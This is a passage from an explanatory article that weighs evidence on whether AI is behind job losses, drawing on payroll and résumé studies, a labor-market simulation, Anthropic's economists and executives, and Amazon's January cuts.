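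Suppose 1,000 of Harrow's 10,000 office workers resign or retire in a normal year, and Harrow doesn't replace them because AI can handle their work. It would end the year with 1,000 fewer jobs, as many as it cut in the original example. But it would have no layoffs to announce, disclose on a state form or report in the official survey. The data would show only a drop in hiring, which also happens when sales are weak.

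Unemployment figures can miss some of these losses too. The Yale measure covers people whose previous job was highly exposed to AI, so it leaves out graduates who have never had a job. Someone who stops looking for work or stays in college does not count as unemployed.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% as much as a human worker, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, through both layoffs and reduced hiring. When AI cost the same as a human, companies dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because they hired fewer people. Unemployment rose less with the cheaper AI because it led companies to expand. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and can't show what is happening in any real economy, but they do show that an absence of layoffs would not prove that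 AI was harmless.

These findings give Munster's argument limited support, because he was writing about people Amazon had dismissed, and most of the evidence for an effect of AI concerns people whom companies never hired. If executives are keeping quiet about AI's largest effect on jobs so far, they are keeping quiet about reduced hiring, as the executives who spoke to Axios in 2025 suggested.

Layoffs could still have risen in occupations exposed to AI while total departures fell, because departures include resignations, and people resign less when jobs are scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

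### McCrory's essay and Amodei's warnings

In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay on X based on 18 months of the company's research. He wrote that he and his colleagues did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people.

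His most relevant evidence is that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the government's list, and complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

McCrory also acknowledged that hiring of young people had softened in highly exposed jobs. That fits the payroll research and is a reason not to rely on unemployment figures alone.

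His boss, Amodei, had been giving different signals. In May, he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill people's time and make them far more productive. In June, he said that significant, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

McCrory and Amodei disagree more about the future than about the present. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment runs until May 2030, so both men could be right if the losses came after July 2027. McCrory accepted that AI could have much more drastic effects if it began to automate innovation, but he did not expect this as soon as Amodei did.

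Executives may be able to conceal the cause of a few hundred thousand job cuts, but they could not hide job losses on the scale Amodei fears, or their cause. With a labor force of 170 million, unemployment of 10% would mean 17 million people out of work, almost 10 million more than in June 2026. If each of those additional people was out of work for four months, employers would have to lay off about 2.5 million more people a month than the usual 1.7 million.

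### What company data add

Studies of individual companies can give more direct evidence of executives' decisions. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. They identified companies adopting generative AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate it. After adoption, junior employment at these companies fell sharply compared with other companies, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline in junior employment again came from slower hiring rather than more departures.

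This method does not depend on how companies explain layoffs. But companies choose when to adopt AI, and one that is already reorganizing or trying to save money may adopt it and stop hiring juniors at the same time. In that case, some of the difference could have appeared without AI.

Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues combined Glassdoor reviews with thousands of company financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years. A related project, the AI Sentiment Tracker, also uses earnings calls and covers more than 3,200 companies, according to the Miami Herald.

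Ma reported that announcements of AI-related layoffs became more frequent as announcements of AI investment did. He thinks companies treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy, because managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return and cutting staff is a quick way to do it. That would be a fourth link between AI and layoffs, in which companies cut jobs to make their AI investment look successful afterward, not because AI can do the work or to fund the investment in advance.

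The correlation between announcements of AI investment and AI layoffs doesn't alone establish that the investment led to the layoffs. Companies have talked more about AI in every context since ChatGPT came out, so both kinds of announcement could have increased for that reason. The study also appears to identify AI layoffs from announcements, in which case it misses companies that cut jobs because of AI and said nothing.

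Ma also found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their companies' productivity. If optimistic managers were generally replacing staff with AI that worked, output per employee should have risen at their companies, so the finding is evidence against widespread, successful replacement of staff by AI. Companies could still have cut jobs in anticipation of AI or to pay for it, since neither reason requires the technology to work yet.

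Other evidence suggests that productivity gains have been patchy. In a French survey in early 2026, only 31% of companies using generative AI said they had already seen gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Rogelberg cited figures from the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies reported getting "nothing out of" AI. Both figures are companies' own assessments, and AI has improved quickly since then.

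Higher productivity would not prove that AI had replaced anyone, because productivity can also rise when a company dismisses surplus staff, as the dispute over Block showed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which tasks the dismissed employees did and who or what does them now.

### Why national data can't settle the case of Amazon

Amazon's 16,000 job cuts in January equal about 1% of the country's layoffs in a typical month, so the national figures would look the same whether AI caused all of them or none. The results for young workers are also weak evidence of whether AI caused Amazon's cuts, because they are averages across thousands of companies, and Amazon dismissed experienced engineers and managers as well.

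ADP removes companies' identities from the payroll records it supplies, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match a company's job losses to its use of AI. Researchers could look for Amazon in résumé data like those that Hosseini and Lichtinger used, and count how many recruiters, engineers or managers left. They would still have to find out whether AI took over the work, whether the savings went to data centers, or whether Amazon had employed too many people.
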